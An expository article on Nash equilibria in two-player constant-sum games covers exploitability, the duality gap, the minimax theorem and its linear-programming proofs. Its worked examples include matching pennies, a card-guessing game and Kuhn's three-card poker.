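# Nash equilibria in constant-sum games: the value, the sets of equilibrium strategies, and distance from them

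## Constant-sum games, mixed strategies and the gain from deviating

A constant-sum game is one in which the players' payoffs add up to the same number whatever the players do. When there are only two players, each can gain only at the other's expense. Chess is a constant-sum game, and so is poker between two people who put up the stakes themselves. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player can do better by changing their own strategy alone. John von Neumann proved the central theorem on two-player constant-sum games in 1928, but according to Raghavan's *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, it received little attention until von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their book in 1944. John Nash defined equilibrium for any number of players and any payoffs around 1950.

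A game may have several Nash equilibria with different payoffs, and if two players each aim for a different one, their strategies may not form an equilibrium. A two-player constant-sum game with finitely many actions can also have several equilibria, but each player gets the same payoff in all of them, and any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. Each player's equilibrium strategies form a convex polytope (a point, a line segment, a triangle or some larger flat-sided shape).

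### Matching pennies and its payoff matrix

Two players each hold a penny, secretly turn it to heads or tails, and reveal it at the same moment. The first player keeps both pennies if they match, and the second player keeps both if they differ. The table shows the winnings of the first player, who chooses the row while the second player chooses the column.

| | Column player shows heads | Column player shows tails |
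|---|---|---|
| Row player shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Row player shows tails | −1 | +1 |

This table is the payoff matrix A, whose entry Aᵢⱼ is the row player's payoff when the row player takes action i and the column player takes action j. A two-player game generally needs a second matrix B for the column player's payoffs. In this game, Aᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ = 0 in every cell, so B = −A and one matrix is enough. Such a game is zero-sum. In a constant-sum game, Aᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ = c in every cell for some fixed number c. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart et al., 2019), which describes a software library for research on games, defines constant-sum games with any number of players as those whose payoffs sum to the same k at every possible ending, with zero-sum games as the case k = 0.

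Whether a game is zero-sum or merely constant-sum often depends on how payoffs are counted. Matching pennies is zero-sum if the payoffs are each player's net winnings, but if they are the pennies each player holds at the end, the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 0, so the payoffs always sum to 2. Chess works the same way. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, score a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0, so the payoffs sum to 1. Subtracting one half from each player's payoff makes the game zero-sum.

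Subtracting a constant from a player's payoffs doesn't change the player's incentives, because a choice between two strategies depends only on the difference between their payoffs. Winning instead of losing is worth 2 pennies whether the payoffs are 2 and 0 or 1 and −1. More generally, Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, prove that the equilibria stay the same even if the amount added to a player's payoffs depends on what the opponent does, since the player has no control over that. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number s multiplies any gain from switching strategies by s, and also leaves the equilibria unchanged. So any result about zero-sum games carries over to constant-sum games, with payoffs shifted and strategies unchanged.

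A two-player game is strictly competitive if the players rank all outcomes, and all gambles between outcomes, in exactly opposite orders. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) proves that multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive constant turns any such game into a constant-sum game.

### Mixed strategies, best replies and equilibrium

A player who always shows heads in matching pennies loses every round to anyone who has noticed, and can avoid this by randomising. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's available actions. The row player's is a list x = (x₁, …, xₘ) of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and the column player's is a similar list y. A pure strategy is a mixed strategy that puts probability 1 on a single action. *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2017)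 explains the benefit of randomising through a player who has to move first. Announcing an action in advance lets the opponent exploit it, but announcing only the probabilities need not. In matching pennies, the opponent gains nothing from knowing that the player will show heads with probability 1/2.

The two players randomise independently, so actions i and j come up together with probability xᵢyⱼ. The row player's expected payoff is the average of the matrix entries under these probabilities:

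xᵀAy = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ yⱼ

In the zero-sum version, the column player's expected payoff is −xᵀAy, so the row player wants xᵀAy to be large and the column player wants it to be small. (Some papers, including *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026), have the row player minimise, which only swaps the signs.) In matching pennies, if the row player shows heads with probability p and the column player with probability q, xᵀAy simplifies to (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is zero when either player mixes evenly.

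A best reply is a strategy that maximizes a player's payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. Suppose the column player shows heads 70% of the time. Heads then earns the row player 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 a round and tails earns −0.4, so the best reply is to show heads every time. There is always a pure best reply, because a mixture's payoff is an average of its actions' payoffs and can't exceed the largest of them. Against an opponent who mixes evenly, both actions earn 0, so every strategy is a best reply.

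In a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Written out, a pair (x*, y*) is an equilibrium if, for all strategies x and y,

xᵀAy* ≤ x*ᵀAy* ≤ x*ᵀAy

The left inequality means that the row player cannot raise the payoff by switching strategies, and the right one means that the column player cannot lower it. Matching pennies has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players show heads and tails with equal probability. If the column player were more likely to show heads than tails, the row player's only best reply would be to show heads every time. The column player's only best reply to that would be to show tails every time, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out the column player favouring tails, and a similar one rules out the row player favouring either side.

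Against an opponent who mixes evenly, a player earns 0 with any strategy, so the even mix earns no more than always showing heads. But only the even mix prevents the opponent from gaining by favoring heads or tails.

The value v of a game is the payoff that the row player can guarantee and that the column player can hold the row player to. In matching pennies v = 0, because an even mix by either player fixes the expected payoff at 0 whatever the other does. An equilibrium strategy is one that guarantees its player the value. X* is the set of the row player's equilibrium strategies, and Y* is the set of the column player's. In matching pennies each set contains only the even mix (½, ½), but in other games the sets can be larger.

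### What switching would gain

Now suppose the row player shows heads 60% of the time while the column player mixes evenly. The expected payoff is 0, the same as at equilibrium, but the column player can gain by deviating.

A player's deviation gain is what that player would gain by switching to a best reply while the other's strategy stays fixed. The row player is the one playing badly but has a deviation gain of 0, because every strategy earns the same against an even mix. The column player is playing the equilibrium strategy but has a deviation gain of 0.2, because the even mix earns 0 on average, while showing tails every time would win 60% of the rounds and lose 40%, for an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

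So a deviation gain is a poor guide to who has made the mistake, and exploitability is the measure to use instead. A strategy's exploitability is how far its payoff falls below the value v when the opponent plays a best reply. For the row player's x this is v − minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ, where (xᵀA)ⱼ is the payoff when the column player always takes action j. For the column player's y it is maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − v, the amount by which the row player's best-reply payoff exceeds the value. The 60% mix earns −0.2 against tails, so its exploitability is 0.2. The even mix has exploitability 0.

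*StratFormer* (2026), which concerns poker, and *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) both define a player's exploitability as the opponent's best-reply payoff minus the opponent's equilibrium payoff. The opponent may not obtain this gain in practice. For example, an opponent who keeps mixing evenly because they never notice the lean towards heads does not gain the 0.2. Timbers and colleagues point out a related limitation, which is that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

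The duality gap of a pair of strategies is the sum of the two players' deviation gains. It also equals the sum of the two strategies' exploitabilities, and the proof takes two lines. Add the row player's gain to the column player's, and the current payoff xᵀAy cancels:

(maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy) + (xᵀAy − minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ) = maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ

Then subtract v and add it back:

maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ = (maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − v) + (v − minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ)

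The two brackets on the right are the exploitabilities of y and of x. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the same second step for games that pass through many states, such as two-player video games. The middle expression, maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ, does not contain v, so, as Timbers and colleagues note, one can work out how far a pair of strategies is from being unexploitable without first solving the game. With payoffs that sum to c instead of 0, the gap is the sum of the two best-reply payoffs minus c. If the players of the 60% example count pennies held, their best replies earn 1 and 1.2, and the gap is again 1 + 1.2 − 2 = 0.2.

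The two sums are equal, but their terms usually differ. Suppose the row player still shows heads 60% of the time and the column player now shows heads 70% of the time.

| | Row 60% heads, column 50% heads | Row 60% heads, column 70% heads |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff to the row player | 0 | 0.08 |
| Row player's deviation gain | 0 | 0.32 |
| Column player's deviation gain | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Exploitability of the row player's strategy | 0.2 | 0.2 |
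| Exploitability of the column player's strategy | 0 | 0.4 |
| Duality gap | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In the right-hand column, the row player already earns 0.08 more than the value. Switching to always showing heads would raise the payoff to 0.4, a gain of 0.32. The row player's deviation gain is therefore the column player's exploitability, 0.4, minus the 0.08 the row player already earns. The column player is losing 0.08 a round, so its deviation gain is the row player's exploitability, 0.2, plus 0.08, or 0.28. Exploitability depends on only one player's strategy, so it is 0.2 for the 60% mix against any opponent, while a deviation gain depends on both strategies.

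A deviation gain is never negative, because a player can always keep the current strategy and gain zero. The duality gap is therefore zero only when both gains are zero, which happens exactly at a Nash equilibrium. For this reason, *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026) uses the gap to score each round of play by an algorithm that is still learning the payoffs.

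An ε-equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. A pair with a duality gap of at most ε is an ε-equilibrium, and an ε-equilibrium has a gap of at most 2ε, as *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) explains. The 60–70 pair is a 0.32-equilibrium with a gap of 0.6, close to the upper bound of 0.64.

Authors define the "exploitability" of a *pair* of strategies differently, so published figures may not be directly comparable. For the 60–70 pair, *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) would report the whole duality gap, 0.6. Timbers and colleagues divide the gap by the number of players, as does *StratFormer*, and would report 0.3. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information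 Games*, takes the largest single deviation gain, 0.32. Ganzfried presents this as an extension of a two-player definition, the larger of the two strategies' exploitabilities, but that definition gives 0.4 for this pair. All of these measures are zero at exactly the same pairs, so the choice matters only when comparing sizes.

### How far a strategy is from equilibrium

Gains and exploitabilities are amounts of payoff. One can also ask how different a strategy is from an equilibrium strategy, with no reference to payoffs, and total variation is the usual measure. The total variation distance between two mixed strategies x and x′ is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

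TV(x, x′) = ½ Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

The distance between two strategies is the least probability that must move between actions to turn one strategy into the other. The factor ½ corrects for double counting, since the sum includes each bit of moved probability both at the action it leaves and at the action it reaches. The 60% mix differs from the even mix by 0.1 on heads and 0.1 on tails, so its distance is 0.1, and moving ten percentage points from heads to tails puts the player at equilibrium. If X* contains more than one strategy, the distance is measured to the nearest one.

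In matching pennies the duality gap is |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|, which is always twice the two players' summed distance from equilibrium. For the first pair in the table the gap is 0.2 and the distance is 0.1, and for the second they are 0.6 and 0.3. Few games have such a fixed ratio, but distance bounds the gain from deviating in every finite game.

Some authors use Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. With two actions the choice hardly matters, because the Euclidean distance is always √2 times the total variation distance (0.141 against 0.1 for the 60% mix). With n actions, a total variation distance of t corresponds to a Euclidean distance between 2t/√n and √2·t. The upper end occurs when all the probability that moves goes from one action to one other. For example, two different pure strategies are at total variation distance 1, the maximum, and at Euclidean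 distance √2. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) uses this √2 in its proofs as a bound on the width of the whole set of mixed strategies. The lower end occurs when the change is spread evenly over all the actions. In a game with 100 actions, a strategy that mixes evenly over the first 50 and one that mixes evenly over the last 50 have no action in common, so their total variation distance is 1, but their Euclidean distance is only 0.2. A constant that relates distance to payoff in a large game can therefore be very different depending on which distance is used.

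A pair of mixes can be close to equilibrium in payoff but far from it in probability. Lazarsfeld and colleagues studied optimistic multiplicative weights, a standard procedure in which two players adjust their mixes each round. For games with two actions per player, they proved that after T rounds the best pair of mixes so far has a duality gap of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the payoffs. They also proved that there is no such guarantee for total variation distance. For any number of rounds, there are games in which every mix the procedure has produced is still far from the equilibrium.

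## A card-guessing game: why every equilibrium has the same value

The value of matching pennies is easy to see. In most games the best strategies are harder to find, and it isn't obvious that the most the row player can guarantee equals the least the column player can hold them to. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two amounts are equal in every finite game. The following card game has a less obvious equilibrium than matching pennies but is small enough to check by hand.

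Raghavan takes the game from a 1963 book by the mathematician Melvin Dresher. One player, the picker, secretly chooses a card numbered 1, 2 or 3. The other player, the guesser, names cards until one is right, and after each wrong guess the picker must say whether it was too high or too low. The guesser then pays the picker the number of guesses it took.

A pure strategy for the guesser is a complete plan, which fixes the first guess and the next guess after every possible answer. Von Neumann introduced strategies of this kind in his 1928 paper. As Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, explains, they reduce a game of many moves to a single choice by each player. Apart from plans that waste a guess, the guesser has five:

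- (a) guess 1, then 2, then 3
- (b) guess 1, then 3, then 2
- (c) guess 2, after which the answer gives the card away
- (d) guess 3, then 1, then 2
- (e) guess 3, then 2, then 1

The picker is the row player and wants the guesser to take as long as possible. The payoff matrix lists the number of guesses.

| | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) | (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Card 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
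| Card 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that the players can't randomise. Whichever card the picker chooses, some plan finds it on the first guess, so the picker can guarantee only 1. The guesser can guarantee to pay no more than 2 by using plan (c), and can't guarantee less, because every other plan takes three guesses for one of the cards. Since these two amounts differ, no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If one were, its payoff would be both the smallest number in its row and the largest in its column, so the picker could guarantee exactly the amount that the guesser could hold the picker to.

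### Mixing closes the gap

Now let the picker choose cards 1 and 3 with probability 2/5 each and card 2 with probability 1/5. The average number of guesses depends on the guesser's plan:

| Plan | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| (a) | 2/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 3 = 2 |
| (b) | 2/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 3 + 2/5 × 2 = 9/5 |
| (c) | 2/5 × 2 + 1/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 2 = 9/5 |
| (d) | 2/5 × 2 + 1/5 × 3 + 2/5 × 1 = 9/5 |
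| (e) | 2/5 × 3 + 1/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 2 |

No plan averages fewer than 9/5 guesses, so the picker has guaranteed 9/5. The guesser can hold the picker to the same amount by using plan (c) with probability 3/5 and plans (b) and (d) with probability 1/5 each:

| Card | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 × 1 + 3/5 × 2 + 1/5 × 2 = 9/5 |
| 2 | 1/5 × 3 + 3/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 3 = 9/5 |
| 3 | 1/5 × 2 + 3/5 × 2 + 1/5 × 1 = 9/5 |

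The value of the game is therefore 9/5. Neither player can do better against the other's mix, so the two mixes are an equilibrium.

The picker chooses card 2 less often than the others because the guesser usually starts with it. A picker who chose all three cards equally often would guarantee only 5/3 guesses on average, since a guesser who always started with 2 would need one guess for card 2 and two for either of the others. The guesser never uses plan (a) because card 3 is twice as likely as card 2 once a guess of 1 has turned out too low, so 3 should come next. Plan (e) is a mistake for the same reason.

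Each player has only one equilibrium strategy in this game. Any strategy that guarantees the picker 9/5 must earn at least 9/5 against each of (b), (c) and (d). It cannot earn more against any of them, because the guesser's mix of these three plans holds the picker to 9/5. Setting all three payoffs equal to 9/5 gives three equations with a single solution, (2/5, 1/5, 2/5). The guesser cannot use (a) or (e) in equilibrium, because each gives the picker an average of 2 when the picker plays this mix. Only one mix of (b), (c) and (d) keeps the picker's average payoff to at most 9/5 on every card.

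### The minimax theorem

Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that, for every payoff matrix A,

maxₓ min_y xᵀAy = min_y maxₓ xᵀAy

where x and y range over all mixed strategies. The left side is the most that the row player can guarantee, and the right side is the least that the column player can hold the row player to. The theorem says that they are the same number, which is the value v. In Roughgarden's terms, having to announce a mix first never costs a player anything, whereas having to announce a card first costs the picker a whole guess.

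It is easy to show that the left side is never larger than the right. For any x and y, the payoff xᵀAy is at least the payoff x guarantees and at most the payoff of a best reply to y, so the row player can't guarantee more than the column player can hold them to. The harder part is showing that the two sides are equal, with no gap like the one between 1 and 2 for pure strategies. The theorem is about finite games, and some games with infinitely many strategies have a gap even when the players can mix.

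The shortest proof of the theorem uses linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Finding a player's best guarantee is a linear program. The picker looks for probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃ and the largest number u such that every plan of the guesser takes at least u guesses on average. The guesser looks for probabilities a to e of the five plans and the smallest number w such that every card takes at most w guesses on average.

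| Picker: make u as large as possible | Guesser: make w as small as possible |
|---|---|
| x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≥ u | a + b + 2c + 2d + 3e ≤ w |
| x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ ≥ u | 2a + 3b + c + 3d + 2e ≤ w |
| 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ ≥ u | 3a + 2b + 2c + d + e ≤ w |
| 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ ≥ u | |
| 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ ≥ u | |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1, none negative | a + b + c + d + e = 1, none negative |

The picker has one inequality for each plan, and the guesser has one for each card. Checking pure strategies is enough, because there is always a pure best reply.

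The next step removes u and w. All the payoffs in the card game are positive, so u is positive as well, and the picker can divide every line by u. Write p₁ for x₁/u, and likewise for p₂ and p₃. Each inequality now has 1 on the right, and the three new numbers add up to 1/u, so making u as large as possible means making p₁ + p₂ + p₃ as small as possible. The guesser divides by w in the same way and gets five numbers q, whose sum should be as large as possible. For any matrix A with positive entries the two programs become:

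- make Σpᵢ as small as possible, with Σᵢ Aᵢⱼpᵢ ≥ 1 for every column j and no pᵢ negative
- make Σqⱼ as large as possible, with Σⱼ Aᵢⱼqⱼ ≤ 1 for every row i and no qⱼ negative

These programs are each other's duals, which means that each one has a variable for every inequality in the other, with the same coefficients. For any p and q that satisfy the inequalities,

Σqⱼ ≤ pᵀAq ≤ Σpᵢ

Multiplying the condition on each column j by qⱼ and adding the results gives the left inequality. Multiplying the condition on each row i by pᵢ and adding gives the right one. If the entries of p and q have the same sum, neither solution can be improved. In the card game, p = (2/9, 1/9, 2/9) and q = (0, 1/9, 3/9, 1/9, 0) both sum to 5/9, which is one divided by the value.

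The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that this always happens. If some p and some q satisfy the inequalities, then both programs have best solutions, with equal sums. The rest of the proof of the minimax theorem is short:

1. If some entries of A are zero or negative, add a constant to all of them. This raises both sides of the theorem by the same constant.
2. Setting every qⱼ to 0 satisfies the second program, and setting every pᵢ to a large enough number satisfies the first, so the duality theorem applies. Let s be the shared sum of the best solutions. It is positive, because a small positive q also satisfies the second program.
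3. Let x = p/s and y = q/s. Each is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so each is a mixed strategy.
4. Dividing the inequalities by s shows that x earns at least 1/s against every column, and that no row earns more than 1/s against y. The row player can therefore guarantee 1/s, and the column player can hold the row player to 1/s.
5. The left side of the theorem is thus at least 1/s and the right side is at most 1/s. The left side is never larger than the right, so both equal 1/s.

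The proof also gives a practical way to find equilibrium strategies, since computers solve linear programs quickly. Each player can compute one from the payoff matrix without knowing which strategy the opponent will choose. Raghavan adds that if all the payoffs are rational, so is the value, and each player has an equilibrium strategy with rational probabilities.

### Other proofs

Von Neumann's 1928 proof predates linear programming, and Kjeldsen finds no system of linear inequalities in it. Von Neumann proved a more general theorem, about continuous functions f(x, y) with a weak form of concavity in x and convexity in y. He showed that one can swap a maximum over one coordinate of x with a minimum over one coordinate of y, and that the function left after each swap still has the required properties. Repeating the swap for all the coordinates gives the theorem.

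The French mathematician Émile Borel had studied similar games in the early 1920s, but he could not prove the minimax theorem, and according to Raghavan he suspected that some games have no value even with mixed strategies. In 1953 Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel was the real founder of game theory. He considered the theorem a minor contribution because it follows easily from facts about linear inequalities known before 1928. Kjeldsen replies that von Neumann had not seen that connection in 1928 and first stated it in a 1937 paper on economic growth. Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani (2024), in *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem*, quote von Neumann's own view that "there was nothing worth publishing until the Minimax Theorem was proved".

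Nash's proof, which Raghavan presents, uses a rule for adjusting strategies. Each player raises the probability of every action that would do better than the current mix, by an amount that depends on how much better, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some pair of mixes unchanged. This pair is an equilibrium because no action does better than the player's current mix. To see why, note that each player uses at least one action that does no better than the mix, so that action gets no increase. If any other action got one, rescaling would lower the first action's probability, and the pair would change. The argument extends to more general games, but it gives no method for finding an equilibrium.

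Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, thinks that Lynn Loomis's 1946 proof of the minimax theorem should be the standard one in textbooks. It starts from the game with one row and one column, where the theorem is trivial, and works up to larger games. Let u be the most the row player can guarantee, using x, and let w be the least the column player can hold the row player to, using y. If every column gives the row player exactly u against x, and every row gives exactly w against y, then xᵀAy equals both u and w, so u = w.

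Otherwise some row or column is not tight. Suppose a column pays the row player more than u against x. (The argument for a row is the same with the players exchanged.) Deleting this column leaves a smaller game, which has a value v′ because the theorem already holds for smaller games. The column player has lost an option, so v′ is at least w. If v′ were greater than u, the row player could shift x slightly towards an equilibrium strategy of the smaller game. This would earn more than u against all the remaining columns, and a small enough shift would still earn more than u against the deleted one. But u is the most the row player can guarantee, so v′ is at most u. Therefore w ≤ v′ ≤ u, and since u is never greater than w, u = w. In the card game, the columns to delete are plans (a) and (e), and in the remaining game every row and column pays exactly 9/5.

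*An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (Calder, 2025) gives another short proof, for undergraduates, of a more general theorem in which the strategy sets need not be sets of probabilities. The proof relies on both sets being convex, meaning that any mixture of two strategies in a set is also in that set. The sets of pure strategies in the card game are not convex, which is why pure strategies can leave a gap.

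### Minimax and duality

The minimax theorem follows from the duality theorem, and mathematicians believed for decades that they had also shown the reverse. In October 1947 George Dantzig described linear programming, which he was developing, to von Neumann. Roughgarden recounts that von Neumann responded with a 90-minute lecture on its theory and said he conjectured that linear programming was equivalent to game theory.

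In 1951 Dantzig published a way to turn any linear program and its dual into a zero-sum game. Each player has one action for every variable in the two programs, plus one extra action. If an equilibrium strategy gives the extra action a positive probability t, dividing the other probabilities by t gives optimal solutions to both programs. If t = 0 and the extra action would earn a negative amount against the strategy, at least one of the programs has no feasible solution. In the remaining case, where t = 0 and the extra action would earn 0, the equilibrium gives no information about the programs.

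In an example from von Stengel, x₁ and x₂ are non-negative, and the problem is to maximize x₂ subject to x₂ ≤ 1. The answer is 1. Since x₁ does not affect the problem, its action in Dantzig's game has payoff 0 against every action. Always choosing that action is therefore an equilibrium strategy, but we can learn nothing about the answer from it.

Dantzig knew about this gap. Later authors, including Raghavan, filled it with Farkas's lemma (or an equivalent argument), which says that a system of linear inequalities has no solution only if some weighted combination of them is a contradiction. But Farkas's lemma proves the duality theorem directly, so Adler (2010), in *The Equivalence of Linear Programs and Zero-Sum Games*, objects that the argument is close to a tautology. Adler instead derived the duality theorem from the minimax theorem, using intermediate theorems by Jean Ville and Albert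 Tucker. Brooks and Reny (2023), in *A canonical game*, then constructed a single game in which every equilibrium gives either best solutions to both programs or a proof that there are none. The minimax theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium, so the duality theorem follows immediately.

Adler and colleagues still find these constructions unsatisfactory because each player's strategy combines variables from both programs, whereas each player has a separate program when we solve a game like Dresher's. They keep the roles separate for two large classes of linear programs, which include all programs with a positive objective and positive constraint limits. Whether this is possible for every linear program is an open problem.

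### Equal payoffs and interchangeable strategies

The following small game, which von Stengel uses for another purpose, has several equilibria:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The row player's only equilibrium strategy is to mix evenly. In equilibrium, the column player can choose column 1 every time, mix evenly between columns 2 and 3, or use any mixture of those two strategies. The row player's expected payoff is 1 in each case, and the following three results show that it must be the same in every equilibrium.

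**All equilibria pay v.** Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then

xᵀAy ≤ xᵀAy′ ≤ x′ᵀAy′

The left inequality holds because the column player cannot lower the row player's payoff in the first equilibrium by switching from y to y′. The right inequality holds because the row player cannot raise their payoff in the second equilibrium by switching from x′ to x. So the row player's payoff in the first equilibrium is at most their payoff in the second. The same argument with the equilibria exchanged gives the reverse inequality, so the two payoffs are equal. The shared payoff is v, because x guarantees the row player at least this payoff and y prevents the row player from getting more. If the two players' payoffs add up to c, the column player gets c − v in every equilibrium.

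**A strategy is part of some equilibrium exactly when it guarantees the value.** Let (x*, y*) be an equilibrium. Its payoff is v, and the column player can't lower it by switching, so x* earns at least v against every strategy and belongs to X*. Similarly, y* belongs to Y*. Conversely, take any x in X*. By the minimax theorem, Y* contains at least one strategy y, and the next argument shows that x and y form an equilibrium.

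**Any strategy x in X\* forms an equilibrium with any strategy y in Y\*.** Since x guarantees the row player at least v and y limits the row player to at most v, the payoff xᵀAy is exactly v. The row player can't get more than v against y, and the column player can't push the payoff below v against x, so neither can gain by switching.

The set of equilibria is therefore the product X* × Y*, the set of all pairs with one strategy from X* and one from Y*. According to Kjeldsen, von Neumann's 1928 paper already defined the two sets and stated that every such pair yields the value.

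These arguments use the finite number of actions only to ensure that X* and Y* are not empty. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) proves that a two-player zero-sum game with arbitrary strategy sets has an equilibrium exactly when the two sides of the minimax equation are equal and each player has a strategy that achieves their common value.

### A game in which interests are not opposed

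Two friends have agreed to meet but have forgotten whether to go to the station or the harbour, and they can't contact each other. Both want to meet, but the row player would rather meet at the station and the column player at the harbour. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column player goes to the station | Column player goes to the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Row player goes to the station | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
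| Row player goes to the harbour | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The payoffs add up to 3 if the friends meet and 0 if they don't, so this is not a constant-sum game. It has three equilibria. In the first, both friends go to the station, and in the second, both go to the harbour. In the third, each goes to their favourite place with probability 2/3 and expects to earn 2/3 wherever they go. The row player's payoffs in the three equilibria are 2, 1 and 2/3.

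All three results fail here, because their proofs assume that whatever the column player loses, the row player gains. The proof that payoffs are equal fails at its left inequality. Let the first equilibrium be the one at the station and the second the one at the harbour. If the row player stays at the station and the column player switches to the harbour, the row player's payoff falls from 2 to 0, although the proof requires it not to fall. The column player has no reason to switch, because doing so lowers their own payoff by 1.

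The second result fails in both directions. Going to the station is part of an equilibrium but guarantees the row player nothing. The proof of this direction fails because a switch that doesn't profit the column player can still hurt the row player. The most the row player can guarantee is 2/3, by going to the station with probability 1/3, but this strategy is not part of any equilibrium. The column player's only best reply is to go to the harbour, which earns them 4/3, compared with 1/3 for the station. The row player's only best reply to that is to go to the harbour every time. The proof of the other direction fails because the column player can gain by meeting the row player more often, even when they can't push the row player's payoff any lower.

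Interchangeability fails in this game. If the row player goes to the station, as in one equilibrium, and the column player goes to the harbour, as in another, they miss each other and both get 0, and either would gain by switching. The proof fails at the step that uses the guarantee x provides, because going to the station earns the row player 2 only if the column player goes there too.

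## Three-card poker: when equilibrium strategies form a set

The card-guessing game has a single equilibrium, but some very simple games have infinitely many. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn made poker simple enough that he could find every equilibrium strategy. The second player in his game has only one equilibrium strategy. The first player has a whole range of them, and the two ends of the range look like two different people's playing styles.

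The deck has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and draws a card. The first player then bets one more chip or passes. After a bet, the second player can call by matching the chip, or fold and lose the chip they already put in. After a pass, the second player can pass or bet one chip. If the second player bets, the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

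### Five decisions

A pure strategy fixes what to do with each card. With any card the first player can bet, pass and later fold, or pass and later call, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 pure strategies. The second player has four options for each card and 64 pure strategies. The full payoff matrix has 1,728 entries, but Kuhn made it much smaller by removing moves that never help:

- Calling with the jack, which can't win, and folding the king, which can't lose.
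- Passing with the king as second player after a pass. A bet risks nothing, and the opponent may call it.
- Betting first with the queen. The jack folds and the king calls, so the bet wins one chip or loses two. Passing and then calling loses no more to the king and gives the jack a chance to bluff.
- Betting the queen as second player after a pass. Again the jack folds and the king calls.

Each of these moves earns strictly less than its alternative against some equilibrium strategy of the opponent, so no equilibrium strategy uses it. Five decisions remain. The first player bluffs with the jack with probability a, calls with the queen with probability b, and bets the king with probability c. The second player calls with the queen with probability q and bluffs with the jack with probability j.

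Suppose the first player has the jack and the second player has the queen. If the first player bets, the result is −2 when the second player calls and +1 when the second player folds. If the first player passes, both pass and the jack loses 1. The average is a(−2q + 1 − q) − (1 − a), or 2a − 1 − 3aq. The other deals work the same way:

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average payoff |
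|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | 2a − 1 − 3aq |
| Jack | King | −1 − a |
| Queen | Jack | 1 − 2j + 3bj |
| Queen | King | −1 − b |
| King | Jack | 1 + j − cj |
| King | Queen | 1 + cq |

The six deals are equally likely, so the first player's expected payoff per deal is a sixth of the sum:

[a − b + q(c − 3a) + j(3b − 1 − c)] / 6

The equilibria are easier to see after some rearranging:

−1/18 + [(q − 1/3)(c − 3a) + (j − 1/3)(3b − 1 − c)] / 6

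If the second player chooses q = j = 1/3, both products are zero and the first player gets −1/18 for any a, b and c. The first player can also make both products zero by choosing c = 3a and b = a + 1/3, and then gets −1/18 for any q and j. The value of the game is therefore −1/18. Kuhn suggests that the first player is at a disadvantage because they have to take the initiative.

No other strategy guarantees the first player −1/18. If c − 3a is positive, the second player can push the payoff below this value by never calling with the queen, and if it is negative, by always calling. Similarly, the second player can do so by never bluffing with the jack if 3b − 1 − c is positive, and by always bluffing if it is negative. The second player can hold the first player to −1/18 only with q = j = 1/3. Starting from a = 1/6 and b = c = 1/2, the first player can make c − 3a slightly positive or negative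 by changing a, and 3b − 1 − c by changing b. If q or j differs from 1/3, one of these changes earns the first player more than −1/18.

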